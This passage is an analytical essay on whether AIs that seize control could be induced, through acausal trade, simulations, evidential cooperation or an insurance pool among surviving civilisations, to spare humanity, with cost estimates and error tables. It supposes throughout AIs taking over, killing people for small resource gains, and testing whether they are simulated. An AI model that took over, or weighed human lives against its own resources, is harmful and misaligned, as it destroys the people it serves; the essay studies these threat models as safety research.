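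Habryka also worried that if promising to simulate a happy outcome were enough to make it likely, he could promise to simulate many early Earths on which AI progressed slowly, and then announce that everyone should expect slow progress. Greenblatt replied in the same discussion that simulating takeovers could save lives in the original world. Those simulations may change what an AI does when it is not being simulated, whereas simulating slow progress has no effect on how fast AI develops anywhere else.

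Matolcsi gave two reasons for running the simulations anyway. One is that he suspects the first AI to take over might follow causal decision theory. Such an AI has no reason to spare anyone if it is sure it is in an original branch. If it suspects that it is simulated, sparing people may bring it a reward by ordinary causation, because the survivors are watching and will respond. He thinks the survivors would lose almost nothing by dividing ten million planets among a million simulations, so they might as well include AIs of this kind.

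Habryka answered that even people don't follow causal decision theory, as their natural responses to threats show. He also thought that anyone who fooled a young superintelligence would probably face retaliation from mature ones. Greenblatt is more open to the idea. In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), he lists simulations as a way to trade with "decision theory naive AIs", though he finds it unclear how they would work out. He also expects that keeping people alive would probably delay an AI's expansion by less than a month and use well under a billionth of the resources it could eventually reach. That share is less than a tenth of Matolcsi's upper estimate. If keeping people alive takes fewer resources, survivors have more room to offer the AI more than it gives up.

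Matolcsi's other reason is that survivors who trade by prediction alone still have to find out how common each goal is among unaligned AIs, and which of those AIs would spare people. Matolcsi asked Habryka how he planned to do this, and guessed there was about a 50% chance it would require some kind of simulation. If it does, their proposals are the same. Habryka describes ordinary acausal trade as coordination "via mutual simulations", so their views may be similar.

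Greenblatt was happy with the argument if prediction could replace simulation without creating anyone who has experiences. Matolcsi accepted the change provided that the AI is updateless and such predictions are possible for minds this complex, but he was unsure about both. In any case, he expected the simulations themselves to use few resources compared with the planets that survivors would hand over.

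Predicting AIs' goals by calculation, instead of simulating the whole process of building AIs, would not make those goals easier to learn. Both methods require the same knowledge of how people build AIs and of the societies in which they do it. A mistake in that knowledge would distort the forecast and the simulations in much the same way.

### Getting a faithful sample

Matolcsi thought it would be easy for survivors to sample the values of unaligned AIs by simulating how people create them. They would start with some large advantages, since they have built a superintelligent AI themselves and know their own history. They could rerun the last years before that AI arrived with small changes, such as a different laboratory in the lead or a training run that went wrong, and see which AIs took over.

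Those simulations would mainly give surviving civilisations information about branches close to their own. For more distant branches, the civilisations would have to invent societies, with less knowledge to go on. The invented societies need not match any that existed, but they must produce AIs with each goal about as often as the real ones do, and nobody knows whether they would.

Two of Matolcsi's other suggestions could make the sample worse. He worried that an AI might conclude that its makers had almost no chance of success, and that survivors were therefore too rare to bother with. To counter this, he proposed simulating some societies even less coordinated than ours, so that the AI would suspect more competent ones existed elsewhere. He also proposed simulating worlds with much less space to conquer, so that the AI would suspect a far larger universe outside. But a careless society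 may build AIs with different goals than a careful one would. If survivors simulated mostly careless societies, they would offer too much for some goals and too little for others.

Soares suggested another source of samples in the comments, after Matolcsi had changed his mind about leftover bits. Survivors could watch for other species evolving in their own territory, wait until one was about to launch an unaligned AI, and use that AI as their sample. They would then not have to invent a society. But there may be no such species within reach, and hiding from its AI might take a lot of resources.

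He then argued that the survivors did not need to hide. In the version with simulations, the AI gives its makers one star and later receives two from the survivors. The survivors could instead introduce themselves, buy the makers from the AI for one star and give the makers a star of their own. Everyone would end up with the same number of stars. The AI only has to foresee that someone might want to buy its makers and therefore keep at least a copy of them. Matolcsi would still run some simulations, because an AI might eventually discover that no friendly aliens live within its reach. It would then still have a reason to keep people alive if it expected civilisations to run simulations.

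The AIs must also be unable to tell that they are in a simulation. Matolcsi thinks it very unlikely that a simulated AI could tell, because the survivors control everything it perceives and could even interfere with its thoughts. The AI also doesn't know what kinds of computer exist outside its world, or whether the physics there is the same. He is confident about this for a young AI that has had little time to investigate, and the plan requires the AI to commit itself while it is still young.

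### The people in the simulations

A faithful simulation of a society that loses control of its AI might contain billions of people who suffer and die. Matolcsi wants the survivors to do everything they can to ensure that everyone they create is eventually glad to have existed. Ideally, nobody would be a victim. Actors from outside the simulation, who had agreed to take part, would control the humans and animals, or these would be philosophical zombies, which behave as if they were conscious but experience nothing. If an AI could spot the difference, the survivors would have to create real people and give them an afterlife good enough to make up for what they had been through. He prefers actors, partly because not everyone believes that a good afterlife can make up for every harm.

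The survivors cannot use a stand-in for the AI in their simulations. If they refused to create AIs that have experiences, an AI in an original branch that noticed it had experiences would know it was not simulated and would have no reason to behave. Matolcsi therefore accepts that some simulated AIs may be conscious and that the survivors would have obligations to them. This is one reason why even an AI that harms its humans gets a server to run on.

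His rule leaves one gap in the sample. An AI might be miserable until the whole universe was paperclips, and wish it had never existed, but refuse to be shut down because it still had paperclips to make. Survivors who followed the rule would never create such an AI. If one arose in an original branch, it could infer from its own misery that it was not in their simulations, and might decide that it could safely kill everyone. Matolcsi thinks this is unlikely, and would rather leave the gap than have survivors create a being that could never be glad of its life.

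## The case for cooperating with many unknown agents at once

Survivors who sample possible AIs still have to reproduce the real AIs' goals at about the right frequencies. Two other proposals require less knowledge of any particular partner. In evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL), agents across a very large universe, or across branches, each do something to promote the values of everyone who reasons as they do, and expect the others to do the same. In Greenblatt's insurance pool, civilisations that don't yet know whether they will keep control of their AIs agree that those that do will compensate the AIs of those that don't.

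### Cooperation among agents who think alike

Caspar Oesterheld (2017), in *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making*, argues that agents who care about distant parts of the universe should all maximise the same weighted sum of one another's values. He starts from a game that the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter described in 1983. Twenty people receive the same letter and must answer C or D without talking to each other. Answering C gives each of the other nineteen people $2, while answering D earns the person $5. Each person earns more by answering D, whatever the others do, but they each get $38 if everyone answers C and only $5 if everyone answers D.

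In Oesterheld's version, the letter also says that the organiser picked people who think alike about strange puzzles. A participant who chooses C then has some reason to expect more of the others to choose it too. She does better with C if her choice raises each other participant's probability of choosing C by more than 5/38, or about 13 percentage points.

The lighthouse keepers could predict each other because each had read the other's biography. Agents in ECL have no such knowledge of each other and rely on their similarity instead. In *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (2023), Johannes Treutlein treats ECL as the special case of acausal trade in which agents rely on similar ways of deciding rather than on simulating each other. He sees no sharp line between the two, though he suspects that only superhuman AIs could do the simulation.

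A short calculation by Oesterheld shows why the agents need not know who their partners are. Suppose that n agents all decide the same way. Each can produce an amount b for its own values, or an amount h for each of k agents picked at random. If they all help, an average agent comes up k times and receives k × h, so helping is better when

k × h > b.

The result doesn't depend on n or on agents who never cooperate. Oesterheld warns that the calculation assumes perfect correlation, identical choices and goals that don't conflict.

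Applied to lost branches, this means that survivors would include the goals of unaligned AIs among those they serve. An AI that reasoned the same way would serve some of the goals of evolved beings, and it could do so by leaving its makers alive, which needs few resources compared with most other ways of serving those goals. Neither the survivors nor the AIs would have to work out which AI killed which civilisation.

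### One weighted sum for everyone

Agents with different goals need a rule for dividing their efforts. Oesterheld and Treutlein both build on a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi. He showed that if a rule never ranks outcome A above outcome B when every agent likes B at least as much as A, then following the rule amounts to maximising a weighted sum of the agents' utilities (numbers for how much each agent values an outcome).

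The agents must also use the same weights. Suppose one agent could make two more obelisks by giving up one crate of paperclips, while another could make two more crates by giving up one obelisk. If both do this, there is one more of each. Treutlein proves that agents with different weights always miss some gains of this kind, provided each can shift smoothly from one good to another. Oesterheld makes a similar point about agents who give their own goals a little extra weight. Two such agents will each keep 100 units when they could have given the other 101, so both end up one unit worse off.

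Survivors who maximise a weighted sum of different agents' values can choose correctly even with quite inaccurate weights. Suppose type A wants paperclips and type B wants gold obelisks, and one unit of resources makes 10 units of what A wants or 8 of what B wants. If A's weight is w and B's is 1 − w, the unit adds 10w to the sum as paperclips or 8(1 − w) as obelisks. Paperclips are better if w exceeds 8/18, about 44%. Survivors who think w is 50% when it is really 60% will still make paperclips, as they would if they knew the true weight.

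An agent of type B loses by joining. It could have made 8 units of obelisks from each unit of its resources, but if it joins, it makes paperclips like everyone else and receives no obelisks from anyone.

### Why type B should take part

B has a reason to join only if some resources suit its goal better than A's. Suppose half of all resources lie in iron-rich galaxies and half in gold-rich ones. A unit of resources makes 10 of what A wants or 8 of what B wants in an iron-rich galaxy, and 8 for A or 10 for B in a gold-rich one. Six agents in ten are of type A, the rest are of type B, and both types own the same mixture of galaxies. If all agents serve themselves, an average unit yields 0.6 × 9 = 5.4 for A and 0.4 × 9 = 3.6 for B.

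The obvious division, making paperclips wherever there is iron and obelisks wherever there is gold, gives each type 5. B gains 1.4, but A loses 0.4 and will refuse. If the agents also turn a fifth of the gold-rich galaxies into paperclips, A gets 5.8 and B gets 4.0, so both gain 0.4.

Weighting values by population share does not produce this division. If A's weight is 60%, its share of the population, paperclips are worth more even in the gold-rich galaxies, by 4.8 to 4, and B again gets nothing. If the weight is 50%, A loses. The two goods are equally valuable in the gold-rich galaxies only if A's weight is 10/18, about 56%, and the agents then need a further rule to settle on a fifth. Oesterheld found the same difficulty in a puzzle about three people sharing two flavours of cake. Whatever the weights, at least one person goes without, except where two people's claims to a flavour tie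 exactly.

Misjudging how common each type is, which did no harm before, now matters. Agents who think the two types are equally common expect 4.5 each without a deal and 5 each from the obvious division, so they accept it. If six in ten agents are really of type A, the type A agents have given up an expected 5.4 for 5, and would have refused the deal had they known the true figure.

Utilities also have no natural unit, so a compromise between an agent that values paperclips and one that values obelisks needs a rule for comparing the two. One method is to scale every agent's utility to run from 0 to 1. Oesterheld objects that this gives a beggar and a millionaire equal weight, so the millionaire would spend half her money on the beggar's wishes and get little back. He prefers weights that give everyone the same gain from the compromise, and thinks scaling utilities by how much they vary is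 a promising way to find them.

Treutlein shows that this scaling can also leave someone worse off. In his example, one player can give up 1 unit so that the other gains 3. The second player is already doing what is best for both and has nothing to offer in return. Their utilities vary equally, so the sacrifice raises the scaled sum, but the first player has no reason to agree to it.

He therefore recommends choosing the outcome first and working out the weights from it. His preferred method is the Nash bargaining solution, which picks the outcome that maximises the product of the players' gains compared with no deal. In the galaxy example, 19% of the gold-rich galaxies become paperclips under this solution. When the players' types are unknown, Treutlein also weights each gain by how common the type is, which raises the figure to 21%. He thinks distant agents might settle on this solution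 independently because it follows from a few plausible axioms.

The agents would still have to agree on what happens without a deal, which is hard to define when they never bargain. The natural choice is that each agent pursues its own goals. In another version, players improve their position by threatening to do something worse. In one of Treutlein's examples of this, a player ends up with 2.75, though both would have had 3 without a deal. He doubts that threats should count in ECL, where nobody can make one, but leaves the question open.

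### Partners of unknown type

To allow for ignorance about partners, Treutlein gives each player a private type, which covers both its values and its circumstances. Let p(t′ | t) be the probability that a player of type t assigns to any other player being of type t′, and let u(t′, t) be what a player of type t′ produces for type t. With n players, type t expects to receive about

(n − 1) × Σ p(t′ | t) × u(t′, t),

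added up over all the types. What a player makes for itself also counts, but if n is huge it hardly affects the total. The formula contains no term for any particular partner, so a player needs to know only how common the types are and what each of them does.

In this formula, seeming rare lowers a type's value as a partner, just as being able to do little for others does. Treutlein calculated how quickly the gains shrink when two equally common types each think the other is rarer than it is, under two kinds of diminishing returns. With square-root returns, four times the resources are twice as good. With logarithmic returns, each doubling of resources adds the same amount, so each of the first few units adds far more than a later one. His formulas give the following gains, compared with what a type gets if everyone serves themselves. The logarithmic column assumes a billion units of resources.

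| Probability each type gives the other | Gain with square-root returns | Gain with logarithmic returns |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 41% | 93% |
| 25% | 5% | 30% |
| 10% | 0.6% | 9% |

Stuart Armstrong, who had studied acausal trade earlier, called the rapid fall in the square-root case a "double decrease". Each type discounts the help it expects from the other, and therefore also gives less help in return. This could easily reduce trade between branches, because an AI that has taken over may conclude that takeovers are common, while survivors may conclude that survival is common. Each would then consider the other rare and offer it little.

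Treutlein assumed that the players start from the same beliefs and differ only in what they have since learned. He thinks the analysis might break down without that assumption. He is also unsure what happens if there are as many types as players. If nearly every AI had a goal of its own, only a few agents would share any given goal, however large the universe. A player could then no longer ignore what it makes for itself, and the trade would look more like one between a few unknown agents.

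The agents may also prefer a smaller group. In one of Treutlein's examples, two players can help each other a lot, while a third benefits from their help but can do little for them. The Nash solution gives the first two players 4.33 each and the third 5.67. The first two could get 5 each by leaving out the third. Treutlein assumes that each player's contribution simply adds to the total, and proves that under this assumption there is always a division that no group would want to leave. But in some cases, every such division leaves somebody worse off than if nobody had cooperated.

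Oesterheld would be less willing to exclude the third player. He argues that agents should help even those who can't help them back, because their decision correlates with the decisions of others who could help them but would get nothing in return. If Soares is right that survivors are rare, the question matters for them, because AIs would then hold nearly all the measure and might do better to cooperate only with one another.

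### Learning the average

An agent that follows the weighted sum doesn't have to identify any one partner, but it must know roughly what its partners want on average. Oesterheld claims only that "at least weak evidence" of this is available. He suggests studying the people on Earth who accept this kind of reasoning, or seem likely to, as a small sample. He also suggests studying the processes that produce values, such as biological evolution, the spread of culture and the transition to superintelligent AI, to predict what values they produce elsewhere. He would combine the two methods by starting from human values and asking which of them evolution tends to favour and which are accidents of our history.

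The evidence is weak, as one example shows. In 2013, Paul Bain and colleagues asked people to imagine society in 2050 after changes such as legal marijuana or the spread of atheism. The most reliable predictor of support for a change was whether people thought it would make others more caring and moral. Oesterheld takes this as a hint about what humans want for distant societies, and so perhaps about what other evolved species want. He calls the finding illustrative, because people might care about kindness only as a sign of welfare and results in social psychology often fail to replicate.

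Even rough knowledge of agents' values could be useful, since Oesterheld's approach needs to benefit many agents, but no particular ones. How rough it can be depends on how values are distributed, and Oesterheld draws two possible maps. On the first, values form small clusters with empty space between them, so a guess that slightly misses a cluster helps nobody. On the second, values fill a compact region, so a guess that misses one agent's values matches another's. The first map closely resembles Soares's disk of thin curves, where most pins land in blank space. Averaging gets around Soares's objection only if the second map is closer to the truth.

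Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded LessWrong, argued that human values are fragile, so that leaving out one small part can ruin the result. An AI that had learned every part of them except boredom might fill the universe with a single perfect experience, repeated for ever. Oesterheld agrees in part, but thinks such a universe would still be far better than one full of suffering. He also points out that people usually worry that an AI won't care what they want, whereas cooperators want to help and lack only information.

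Oesterheld's maps show the values of evolved agents, and he gives paperclip maximisation as an example of a goal in the space they leave empty. This is a serious problem for survivors, because if they estimated average values from evolution and culture, they would promote welfare, fairness and kindness, and offer nothing to the AIs that hold the planets they want. They would have to study how people build AIs instead. Oesterheld does expect that many civilisations eventually create superintelligent AIs whose values may differ from their makers', but he leaves the details to separate notes.

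The average must also exclude AIs that don't reason this way, because helping them is no evidence that anyone will help in return. Survivors therefore need to know which goals are common and which go together with cooperative reasoning. They must also believe that their decisions correlate with those of an AI that took over. Researchers have begun to examine this. CLR's *Overview*, a list of work on ECL kept by the Center on Long-Term Risk, includes two 2023 pieces, *Are our choices analogous to AIs' choices?* and *Can we benefit the values of distant AIs?* The centre did some of the early research but does not currently prioritise the subject.

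Many people have told Oesterheld that if other agents' values are so uncertain, everyone should serve their own. He replies that people don't know how common their own values are either. On a planet where everyone had the same values, an inhabitant might reasonably give little weight to any other set, but people on Earth already disagree about a great deal. He also thinks people can postpone the question by making sure that their successors, who will know more, reason well about cooperation. Survivors with superintelligent AIs are those successors, so they would have to answer it.

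Survivors will still do less for a goal if they are unsure what it is. Oesterheld notes that even heavily weighted values will hardly affect decisions if nobody knows what they are. If survivors are sure that some AIs want paperclips but have only a vague idea of what the others want, they will put most of their effort into making paperclips.

### The insurance pool

Greenblatt's insurance pool, which he and Soares debated under Matolcsi's post, relies more on civilisations' ignorance of their own risk than on their similarity. He imagines that each civilisation now puts its chance of takeover at 50%, but could think for a while and learn that it is either 99.99999% or 0.0000001%. All of them would prefer to make the deal before thinking further, just as the smoker would have joined the cancer pool at the age of ten. He thinks real people rarely insure themselves so early because of irrationality,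 legal obstacles and the eagerness of high-risk people to join.

Greenblatt put the chance of takeover at 35% for our own world, and took Soares's estimate to be about 85%. If 35% of a pool's members lose control and every member has promised a millionth of its resources, nearly two members keep control for each one that loses it. The AI in each lost world can then receive almost two millionths of a universe, which is more than 180 times the hundred-millionth that Matolcsi allowed for a year's delay. If 85% lose control, it can receive about 18 times Matolcsi's figure.

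Greenblatt's pessimistic figure is that one civilisation in a thousand survives. If each survivor gave a millionth, there would be about a billionth for each lost world. An AI would lose ten times that by delaying for a year, so the members would have to promise ten times as much, unless the AI needed to wait only a month or so.

Soares restated the proposal with larger deductions. If one member in a thousand survives, and distance, transaction costs and an extra incentive for the AI reduce the offer by another factor of a thousand, a promise of a millionth of a universe shrinks to a trillionth. That is still nearly 40 billion stars, which is easily enough to compensate for one solar system but only a ten-thousandth of what could be lost through a year's delay.

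His main objection was still that the members might all fail together. If the technical problem is equally likely to be solvable by all of them or by none, there is a 50% chance that nobody will be left to honour the trade, however many members the pool has.

### Better offers elsewhere

Soares also doubted that competent civilisations would want to spend their insurance budget on strangers. He imagined one with a small group of rogues who had a low probability of staging an uprising and launching an AI before it was ready. The civilisation could study these rogues, work out exactly what their AI would want and offer it a deal directly. He expected so many opportunities like this that they would use up the whole budget before anyone noticed humanity's request.

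A civilisation knows who its own rogues are, what they are building and how likely they are to succeed, but it knows hardly any of this about a species in another galaxy. If it offers resources to protect a distant world, it must accept the remaining uncertainty in its forecast, so even a generous offer secures less protection.

Soares also asked why distant survivors would trade with the AI at all. If they could work out what humanity's AI wanted, perhaps they could also work out who had died and recreate those people themselves. Greenblatt granted that survivors could use the same galaxies to give more people happy lives, and that it may be odd to insist on preventing deaths in the original world. But he argued that those who do care about preventing these deaths can do so using very few resources.

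The AI may also have other offers, and a pool would have to offer more. Even if it did, Soares worried that an alien species might trade for the wrong thing, such as freedom and a supply of wishes for every human, in a form that many humans would not survive. The pool's members therefore need to understand people as well as AIs.

Soares describes the contract as "void if you try to read the fine print". To join, a civilisation must set aside what it knows about its own competence. He thinks that is reasonable if what it gains is worth more than the information. An agent loses almost nothing by ignoring a distant digit of pi, but ignoring how well it can think may affect every judgement it makes, including its judgement of the contract. He suspects that competent civilisations would see the pool as an attempt by the incompetent to fleece them.

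### Chances judged beforehand

James Faville, another commenter, replied that if humanity succeeds, the superintelligent AI it builds would make any deal, not present-day humans, who can neither predict aliens nor rescue them. Such an AI can ignore how competent its makers were without impairing its own thinking.

He divided a civilisation's competence into facts about its history, down to the arrangement of atoms, and logical facts about what kind of AI a civilisation with that history tends to build. Neither kind alone is enough to tell who will survive. An agent could therefore learn everything about its partner's history and still decide without using the logical facts, much as it might ignore a digit of pi.

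On this view, the chance of survival that matters is the one estimated beforehand. Faville thought that this would make Soares's 2⁻⁷⁵ irrelevant, and that AIs would use something closer to the 85% chance of takeover, which leaves 15% for survival. He saw nothing unusual in trading with an agent that may turn out not to exist. People who badly want insurance offer excellent terms, and an agent willing to consider partners that may not exist has more offers to choose from. It will sometimes give up resources for nothing, so the terms have to be good enough to make up for that.

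Faville's reply answers the charge of fleecing better than it answers the worry about shared failure. If a quantum coin decides who survives, the survivors exist in other branches and do compensate the AI. If a logical fact rules out survival in every branch, an AI that spares its makers gives up a planet for compensation it would have received only if logic had been different. This removes the reason trade between branches seemed easier to accept than other updateless bargains, which was that the other party is real.

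He also conceded that people buy insurance to avoid the worst outcome, so a deal that looks excellent on average but sometimes fails everyone at once is not really what they want. He suggested that an agent might first use such deals to increase its expected resources, then exchange those for firmer guarantees.

Faville also wrote that the pool could fail if the AI had a better use for its resources, if finding its partners took too many resources, or if the survivors put so many conditions on what they handed over that it lost most of its value. He gave a 30% chance that some kind of insurance trade saves humanity to a substantial extent, assuming that nothing requiring fewer resources does. He gave about 15% to something resembling ECL and 10% to other similar schemes. These are rough personal guesses from someone who had followed Soares's objections closely and still took the idea seriously.

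### Who belongs to the pool

Before giving up any resources, a surviving member has to find a civilisation that lost control of its AI, establish that this civilisation would also have given up resources if it had kept control, and learn what the AI wants. Members could make the last step easier by working out the overall mix of what the AIs in members' worlds want and dividing the resources they give in the same proportions, as Matolcsi's sampling does.

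Averaging over many civilisations helps less with uncertainty about which ones would have honoured the agreement. Suppose only half of the lost civilisations would have done so, and the winners can't tell which half. If the winners spread the benefits across the AIs in all the lost worlds, each AI gets half as much as it would if they could exclude the other half. Worse, each AI gets the same amount whether or not its makers would have honoured the agreement, so the agreement gives the makers no reason to honour it. They might still do so because similar civilisations would probably make the same choice, but then they are relying on ECL and the pool adds nothing.

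## How wrong can the forecast be before a deal fails?

Survivors who sample possible AIs, or estimate what many agents want on average, will get some of the shares wrong, so some AIs will receive less than they should. Whether those AIs still spare people depends on how generous the offer is. If survivors offer a hundred times what the AIs give up, an AI still gains when it receives only a fiftieth of its proper share. If they offer only 10% more than the AIs give up, a small mistake is enough to ruin the deal.

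### The condition for a trade

When all unaligned AIs want the same thing, the survivors need only offer enough to make up for the measure of the branches they lost. A few lines of algebra extend this to AIs with different goals. A value type is a class of AIs that would find the same payment equally good, such as all AIs that want as many paperclips as possible.

Suppose survivors hold a share s of the measure and AIs hold the remaining 1 − s, leaving out branches with neither. The survivors spend a fraction f of their resources on payments. Type i's true share of the AIs that took over, by measure, is pᵢ. The survivors forecast this share as qᵢ and spend a share qᵢ of the payments on what type i wants. Each AI gives up a fraction c of its resources if it spares its makers.

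Now take an AI of type i that values resources linearly in every branch, so that twice as much is always twice as good. If all AIs of its type spare their makers, they give up (1 − s) × pᵢ × c between them. The survivors' branches give the type s × f × qᵢ in return. It gains, or at least breaks even, when

s × f × qᵢ ≥ (1 − s) × pᵢ × c.

If the forecast is exactly right, qᵢ equals pᵢ and they cancel, leaving the same condition for every type. This confirms Matolcsi's argument that variety alone does no harm.

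If the forecast is wrong, the deal needs some slack. Let

M = s × f / ((1 − s) × c).

This margin is the number of times the payments would cover everything the AIs give up. Type i accepts if pᵢ/qᵢ is no more than M, so a type that receives half its proper share needs a margin of at least 2. In bits, survivors can underrate a type by at most

log₂ M = log₂[s × f / ((1 − s) × c)].

Doubling the payments raises the tolerable error by one bit, and doubling the price lowers it by one bit. If only half the survivors honour the deal, it falls by another bit.

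Soares's figures have survivors spend everything they own to make up for one star. With those figures, the formula allows an error of 45 bits, but he expected 50 bits of error to remain.

The formula assumes that the AI knows both its true share and what it will receive. An AI that doesn't know them would have to use its own estimates.

### A case with three types

Suppose half of the AIs that took over want paperclips, 30% want obelisks and 20% want tungsten cubes. The survivors think cubes are the most common goal and divide their payments accordingly.

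| What the AI wants | True share | Share of payments | Margin needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paperclips | 50% | 25% | 2 |
| Obelisks | 30% | 25% | 1.2 |
| Tungsten cubes | 20% | 50% | 0.4 |

With a margin of 1, only the AIs that want cubes accept, although all three types would accept if the forecast were right. With a margin of 1.5, only the AIs that want paperclips refuse, so people survive in half of the lost branches. With a margin of 2, all three types accept, though the paperclip AIs only just break even.

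The average error is a poor guide to how many AIs will refuse. Statisticians measure it with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which adds up pᵢ × log₂(pᵢ/qᵢ) over all the types. Here it is about 0.31 bits, well within the 0.58 bits that a margin of 1.5 allows, even though people in half of the lost branches die. The average is low because the survivors overpay for cubes, which doesn't help an AI that wants paperclips. In Soares's picture of a few real AIs among many imaginary ones, the survivors underpay every real type by the same factor, so the average error equals the error for each type.

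A wrong forecast can save people whom a correct one would not. If the margin is 0.5, survivors who divide their offers correctly offer every AI half of what it gives up, and every AI refuses. With the mistaken forecast in the table, the AIs that want cubes still accept. Survivors who can't offer every AI enough should therefore concentrate on some of the types, which can save up to half of the lost branches when the margin is 0.5.

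However, the surviving civilisations must all concentrate on the same types of AI. If each picked its types by tossing quantum coins, the payments would average out across the branches and every AI would again receive too little. Civilisations that cannot communicate would need some obvious rule for choosing, such as starting with the most common goals, and they would have to independently reach the same conclusion about which goals those are.

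### One star or one year

Suppose people survive in a tenth of the branches and spend a ten-millionth of their resources on the trade, which Matolcsi thinks they could raise quite easily. With a perfect forecast, they can compensate an AI for giving up as much as about 1.1 × 10⁻⁸ of its resources.

If the AI gives up just one star in 2⁷⁵, its sacrifice is far below this limit. The margin is a factor of about 4 × 10¹⁴, so survivors can underrate a type by about 48 bits and the AI would still accept one part in 400 trillion of its proper share.

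If sparing people delays the AI by a year, and the delay loses it a hundred-millionth of what it could reach, the margin is only 1.1. The tolerable error falls to about 0.15 bits. A type that makes up half of the AIs must then receive at least 45% of the payments, and hardly any forecast of unknown AIs' goals could be that accurate.

Survivors can tolerate larger errors by spending more. If they spend a hundred-thousandth of their resources, which is about the limit in Nelson's Open Promise, they can tolerate an error of about 7 bits. A type could then receive a hundredth of its proper share and still gain from the deal.

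The 75-bit threshold therefore applies only to an AI that gives up a star and loses no time. For an AI in a hurry, the room for error is much smaller and depends mostly on how long sparing people would take.

### Where the prices come from

Because the universe is expanding faster and faster, nothing launched today can ever reach galaxies that are now more than 16.5 billion light years away (Toby Ord, *The Edges of Our Universe*, 2021). About 20 billion galaxies are within that distance, containing between 10²¹ and 10²³ stars, which is consistent with Soares's figure of 2⁷⁵.

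The limit shrinks by about one light year every year. Volume depends on the cube of the radius, so the share lost each year is about three parts in 16.5 billion. Ord gives it as roughly one part in 5 billion, or three galaxies. The share hardly depends on the speed of the AI's ships, as long as they travel faster than about 2% of the speed of light. These figures assume that dark energy keeps speeding up the expansion, as the standard model of cosmology predicts. If it does not, an AI might lose much less by delaying.

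Matolcsi raised this figure about fifty-fold, to one part in a hundred million, because other civilisations might be expanding towards the AI. He reasoned that the nearest of them is probably at least 100 million light years away, or it would have reached Earth already. Light travels a hundred-millionth of that distance in a year.

Matolcsi put the most an AI could lose by starting a year later at one part in a hundred million, but the loss in volume could be about three times as large. If rivals closed in from every side at nearly the speed of light, the AI's territory would end up as a ball with a radius of about 50 million light years. Starting a year later would shrink the radius by half a light year, or one part in a hundred million, and the volume by about three parts in a hundred million. Survivors who spent a ten-millionth of their resources would then cover only about a third of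 what the AIs gave up, and if the payments were divided in proportion, the AIs would refuse even with a perfect forecast. If the survivors spent a hundred-thousandth, the AIs would still accept with a forecast error of up to about 5 bits.

That is a pessimistic case, and a full year is too long if Greenblatt is right to expect less than a month. In Redwood Research's notes on fatalities from AI takeover, he compares several ways of sparing people. Preserving the Earth's environment would take the most resources, though probably still less than a billionth of the total. An AI could use less by boiling the oceans and keeping people alive in shelters. It might use only about a trillionth by scanning people's brains and running them as software, which Greenblatt counts as death if the people scanned would object to it on reflection. Matolcsi would also offer less for scanned minds, so an AI that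 scanned people would save resources but might receive less in return.

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, had reached a similar range in 2023, in a comment on Soares's post *But why would the AI kill us?* He guessed that an AI would gain between a trillionth and a billionth more resources by killing people, and that keeping the Earth livable would slow it down by closer to a month than a year. He added that researchers who expect AI to develop extremely fast, as Soares and his colleagues do, should expect a delay of only hours or days. If he is right, an AI would give up even less by sparing people in the kind of takeover they expect.

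The table gives the tolerable error at each price if people survive in a tenth of the branches.

| What sparing people costs the AI | Share of its resources | Error if survivors spend 10⁻⁷ | Error if survivors spend 10⁻⁵ |
|---|---|---|---|
| One star | 2⁻⁷⁵ | 48.6 bits | 55.2 bits |
| Running scanned minds | 10⁻¹² | 13.4 bits | 20.1 bits |
| One year's delay, no rivals | 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 5.8 bits | 12.4 bits |
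| A billionth of its resources | 10⁻⁹ | 3.5 bits | 10.1 bits |
| One year's delay, Matolcsi's figure for rivals | 10⁻⁸ | 0.15 bits | 6.8 bits |

An AI might also want to wait for its own reasons. Ord points out that a year's delay is worthwhile if it improves the chance of a successful launch by at least one part in 5 billion. An AI that spent a year checking its designs would lose nothing more by sparing people during that year, unless it wanted to use the Earth in the meantime.

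### When restraint costs more

Soares shares Habryka's worry that people left alive might build a rival AI, and argues in *But why would the AI kill us?* that taking them apart is probably easier than guarding against this. A deal can easily account for this risk. If leaving people alive gives a rival AI a one-in-a-million chance of taking everything, the first AI would need an extra millionth of its resources as compensation, a hundred times as much as for Matolcsi's year of delay. Survivors in a tenth of the branches would then have to spend about nine millionths of their resources, even with a perfect forecast.

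Christiano thinks the risk would be far smaller. He expects that even a moderately advanced civilisation could spend much less than a trillionth of its resources on security and have much less than a one-in-a-billion chance of serious trouble from humanity. Another commenter suggested that guarding each human with several superintelligences would take few resources compared with keeping the human alive. Soares still considers it simpler to remove people than to watch them, but he was writing about an AI that is completely indifferent to people and would kill them for any gain at all. An AI that expects payment has to consider how large that gain would be, and Soares gives no figure for it.

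He also points out that the biosphere would freeze if an AI enclosed the Sun to collect its energy, and that the AI could burn the biosphere for fuel. Christiano thinks the time the AI would save by burning it is negligible compared with the delay from keeping the Earth livable.

Competition between AIs could increase what survivors must offer by much more. Going a few days faster gains AIs as a group almost nothing, but one AI that gets ahead may take a much larger share from the others. Christiano thinks this is the most likely reason humanity would die after a takeover. If sparing people made an AI lose half of what it would otherwise win, and people survived in a tenth of the branches, the survivors in each of those branches would have to offer four and a half universes. AIs that trusted one another could avoid this by all agreeing to slow down. Soares doesn't expect long fights over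 resources, because he thinks a single AI would quickly gain a decisive advantage.

Killing people may also help an AI to take over. A commenter on Redwood Research's notes argued that an AI only slightly cleverer than humanity would have to worry about missiles, sabotage and rival AIs, but could remove most of these dangers with an engineered virus once it had enough robots. Greenblatt replied that people who stage coups often do best by avoiding bloodshed, and that an AI could build power gradually without provoking a stronger response.

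If sparing people lowered an AI's chance of victory from 100% to 99%, survivors in a tenth of the branches would have to use 9% of everything they own to compensate the AI. They are therefore much more likely to be able to protect people from an AI that has already won than from one still fighting.

An AI may also be impatient. In Greenblatt's example, it would lose much more than a millionth of what it values by waiting a month. The survivors would then have to give up much more than nine millionths of their resources, which would probably take them past Nelson's limit. Greenblatt estimated a chance of about 20% that an AI with a slight wish to keep people alive would let them die anyway, because of impatience, competition or failure to act on so small a wish. His estimate covers all small motives for sparing people, not just trade.

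Some objectors count what the AI would give up as an amount rather than a share. One commenter on Redwood Research's notes observed that a billionth of the reachable universe could still be a galaxy of a hundred billion stars, and that an AI with only a slight liking for people would rather have the galaxy. Another assumed that keeping a person alive takes a hundred times their weight in matter, and calculated that a computer made of that matter could do as much work in a second as all of today's computers could do in about three billion years.

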